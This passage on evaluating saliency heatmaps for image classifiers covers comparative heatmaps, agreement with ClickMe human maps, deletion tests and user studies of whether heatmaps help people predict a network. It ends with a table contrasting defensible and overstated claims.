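There are also mixed questions, such as why the network chose "husky" over all other dogs.

An example shows how much the choice of question can change a score. Suppose we know exactly how much each of four image regions contributes to the model's scores for "husky" and "malamute".

| Region | Husky score | Malamute score | Difference |
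|---|---|---|---|
| Ears and muzzle | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Blue eyes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Flank | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Snow | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The "husky" column is the correct heatmap for "Why a husky?", and the "difference" column is the correct heatmap for "Why a husky and not a malamute?" If a ClickMe player ranked the regions in the same order as the "husky" column, the "husky" heatmap would have a rank correlation of 1.00 with the human map. The "difference" heatmap would have a correlation of only 0.11, although it is just as accurate.

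ClickMe players saw no alternative label, so at best they painted the features that identify a husky, and some may have painted only those that identify a dog. Scoring a comparative heatmap fairly would require a new human target, perhaps maps from players who see both labels and paint what distinguishes the two breeds.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* adapts the deletion test to comparative heatmaps. The test removes the highlighted pixels and tracks the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, rather than the probability of one class. If the highlighted pixels are what the model uses to tell a husky from a malamute, removing them should shift the probabilities towards "malamute". A researcher can use this test to check whether the heatmap explains the intended comparison before deciding whether a human map is suitable for scoring it.

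### The case for human agreement

One good argument for measuring agreement with people is that it can expose models that rely on the background. For example, a faithful heatmap that lies mostly on background snow will score poorly against a ClickMe map.

Agreement with human maps works as a rough screen for shortcuts, but an average score can hide a shortcut that affects few images. Suppose heatmaps normally score 0.40, and 5% of the images contain a watermark that reduces the score to 0. The average falls only to 0.38. Looking at the lowest-scoring images individually would be more likely to reveal the watermark.

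An outline of the object is also a better target for this purpose, because a heatmap on the husky's flank can score as badly against a ClickMe map as a heatmap on the snow.

A second argument is that human agreement measures human-likeness directly. Comparing a heatmap with a human map is the right way to test whether a network uses the same regions as people, without assuming the answer in advance. But the score compares two maps, so it measures the similarity between a network and people only if the heatmap shows the regions the network uses and the human map shows the regions people use.

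The remaining argument is that people may understand familiar-looking explanations better. A faithful heatmap of scattered pixels is of little use to someone who can't interpret it. But familiarity can also increase trust without improving understanding.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses this risk for explanations that highlight words in a text. Readers who don't know the right answer may trust the model more when the highlighted words match what they expected. By the same reasoning, a heatmap on the husky's face could make people trust the watermark network.

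Jacovi and Goldberg also show why faithfulness doesn't guarantee understanding. They studied systems in which one part selects words and another predicts from only those words, so the highlighted words are the only ones the prediction uses. For one system, a separate classifier that saw only the positions of the highlighted words, not the words themselves, reached 69% accuracy on film reviews, where chance was 50%. The highlighting can therefore carry information that a reader wouldn't think to look for, although the experiment doesn't prove that the system used that information.

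### Do heatmaps help people predict a model?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* tested understanding by asking people to predict a network's answers. The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and, after screening, kept about 240 for each of three tasks. Each person saw one kind of heatmap, no heatmap, or a control map marking whatever stands out in the picture regardless of the network.

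Participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, the maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated the procedure twice more. The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had no maps, averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

The tasks were:

- **Husky or wolf:** the network relied on the background. It was wrong on half of the images, so knowing the animals was not enough to predict its answers.
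- **Leaves:** the network distinguished the two plant families.
- **Kit fox or red fox:** a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused these classes, and half of the images shown were misclassified.

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over having no maps.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
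| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most on the husky task. In the last round, people who had trained with it predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, versus 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. But ClickMe players would mostly have left the background unpainted, so the most useful heatmaps in the study would probably have had low human agreement. The study didn't measure this agreement, but the result is strong evidence against using resemblance to a human map as a substitute for usefulness.

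No method helped with the foxes. The researchers suggest this is because the highlighted parts of the two species look so similar that knowing where to look isn't enough. Across the three tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the tasks also differed in other ways.

Faithfulness, measured by deletion, didn't predict usefulness either. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. So a researcher who wants to know whether a heatmap helps people has to test it with people.

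### Do people find human-chosen regions easier to use?

Müller and colleagues tested a simpler use, recognising a picture from a small part of it. They reused the 60 photographs and human maps from their earlier comparison of gaze, drawing and Grad-CAM, and added XRAI heatmaps. They made four versions of each photograph, each showing only the area in the top 5% of one map, and blacked out the rest.

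In the main test, 24 people saw a label such as "lighthouse", then one of these versions, and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels always came from the most similar category, so a lighthouse might appear with the label "windmill". The researchers also gave the same images to the ResNet-152 that the heatmaps explained. For pictures of objects, the last column shows how often the correct category was among the model's top five predictions.

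| Source of the visible region | Human errors, objects | Human errors, indoor scenes | Human errors, landscapes | Network correct, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

People made fewer errors overall with regions that other people had chosen, which gives some support to the idea that human-like maps are easier to use. The results by image type fit that idea less well. In the earlier study, Grad-CAM overlapped more with human drawings on objects than on indoor scenes. Yet on objects, people made many more errors with its regions than with human ones, while on indoor scenes the two were equally easy to use.

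An overlap score can't distinguish a harmless miss from one that leaves out the detail needed to identify the scene. Many parts of an office can identify the room, but a lighthouse has one distinctive part, and a region that just misses it is probably useless. Müller and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM often selected the base of a lighthouse and left out the top.

The network's results bear on the missing premise that networks rely on the same regions as people. It recognised objects better from human drawings than from the Grad-CAM regions meant to explain it. This shows that the network can use what people mark, at least for lighthouses and windmills, but not that it relies on those regions when the whole picture is visible. It did much worse with the gaze regions, even though they overlapped substantially with the drawings. The researchers suspect that the gaze regions' scattered shapes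 were the cause.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether heatmaps are useful in practice, because people would recognise the complete photograph more easily than any 5% of it. They also cite two earlier studies in which adding heatmaps to complete pictures didn't improve people's classifications, even when the highlighted regions were highly relevant.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision transformers by testing how well people understood their individual features, the visual patterns that a network detects internally. Participants saw example images with heatmaps of where a feature was active, then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

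Colin and colleagues also measured how much the regions important to each network overlapped with those people attend to. Across the six networks, this overlap correlated at 0.14 with how well people located the features, 0.21 with how well their descriptions fitted the images, and 0.30 with how much they agreed on a description. None of these correlations is significant, but with six networks, only a correlation above about 0.81 would be. The study therefore doesn't support a link between a network's agreement with people and how well people understand its features, but it doesn't rule one out.

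Participants were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least about what the features were. High ratings for a familiar-looking explanation would therefore be weak evidence that people have understood the model.

### What a report may claim

The wording of a result should match the evidence behind it. The table gives a defensible statement and a common overstatement for each kind of evidence.

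| Evidence | Defensible wording | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One method scores higher on ClickMe for the same network | "Its heatmaps resemble ClickMe maps more closely on this metric" | "It explains the network more accurately" |
| One network scores higher under the same heatmap method | "Its gradient maps are closer to the human maps" | "It sees more like a person" |
| Hiding the highlighted region lowers the class score | "The score is sensitive to hiding this region with this fill" | "The network recognises the dog by its face, as people do" |
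| A heatmap highlights a planted cue | "The method found this cue in this network" | "The method will find any shortcut" |
| People recognise a picture from the highlighted part | "The region contains enough information for people to do this task" | "The network used this information" |
| People prefer a heatmap or rate it highly | "Participants preferred it" | "Participants understood the network better" |
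| People predict new answers better after seeing heatmaps | "The heatmaps helped these participants predict this network on this task" | "The heatmaps make the network understandable" |

"The network focuses on the face" is a claim about the network, so it requires evidence that the heatmap faithfully reflects what the network uses. A ClickMe score alone only shows that the heatmap highlights the face and that people marked it too.
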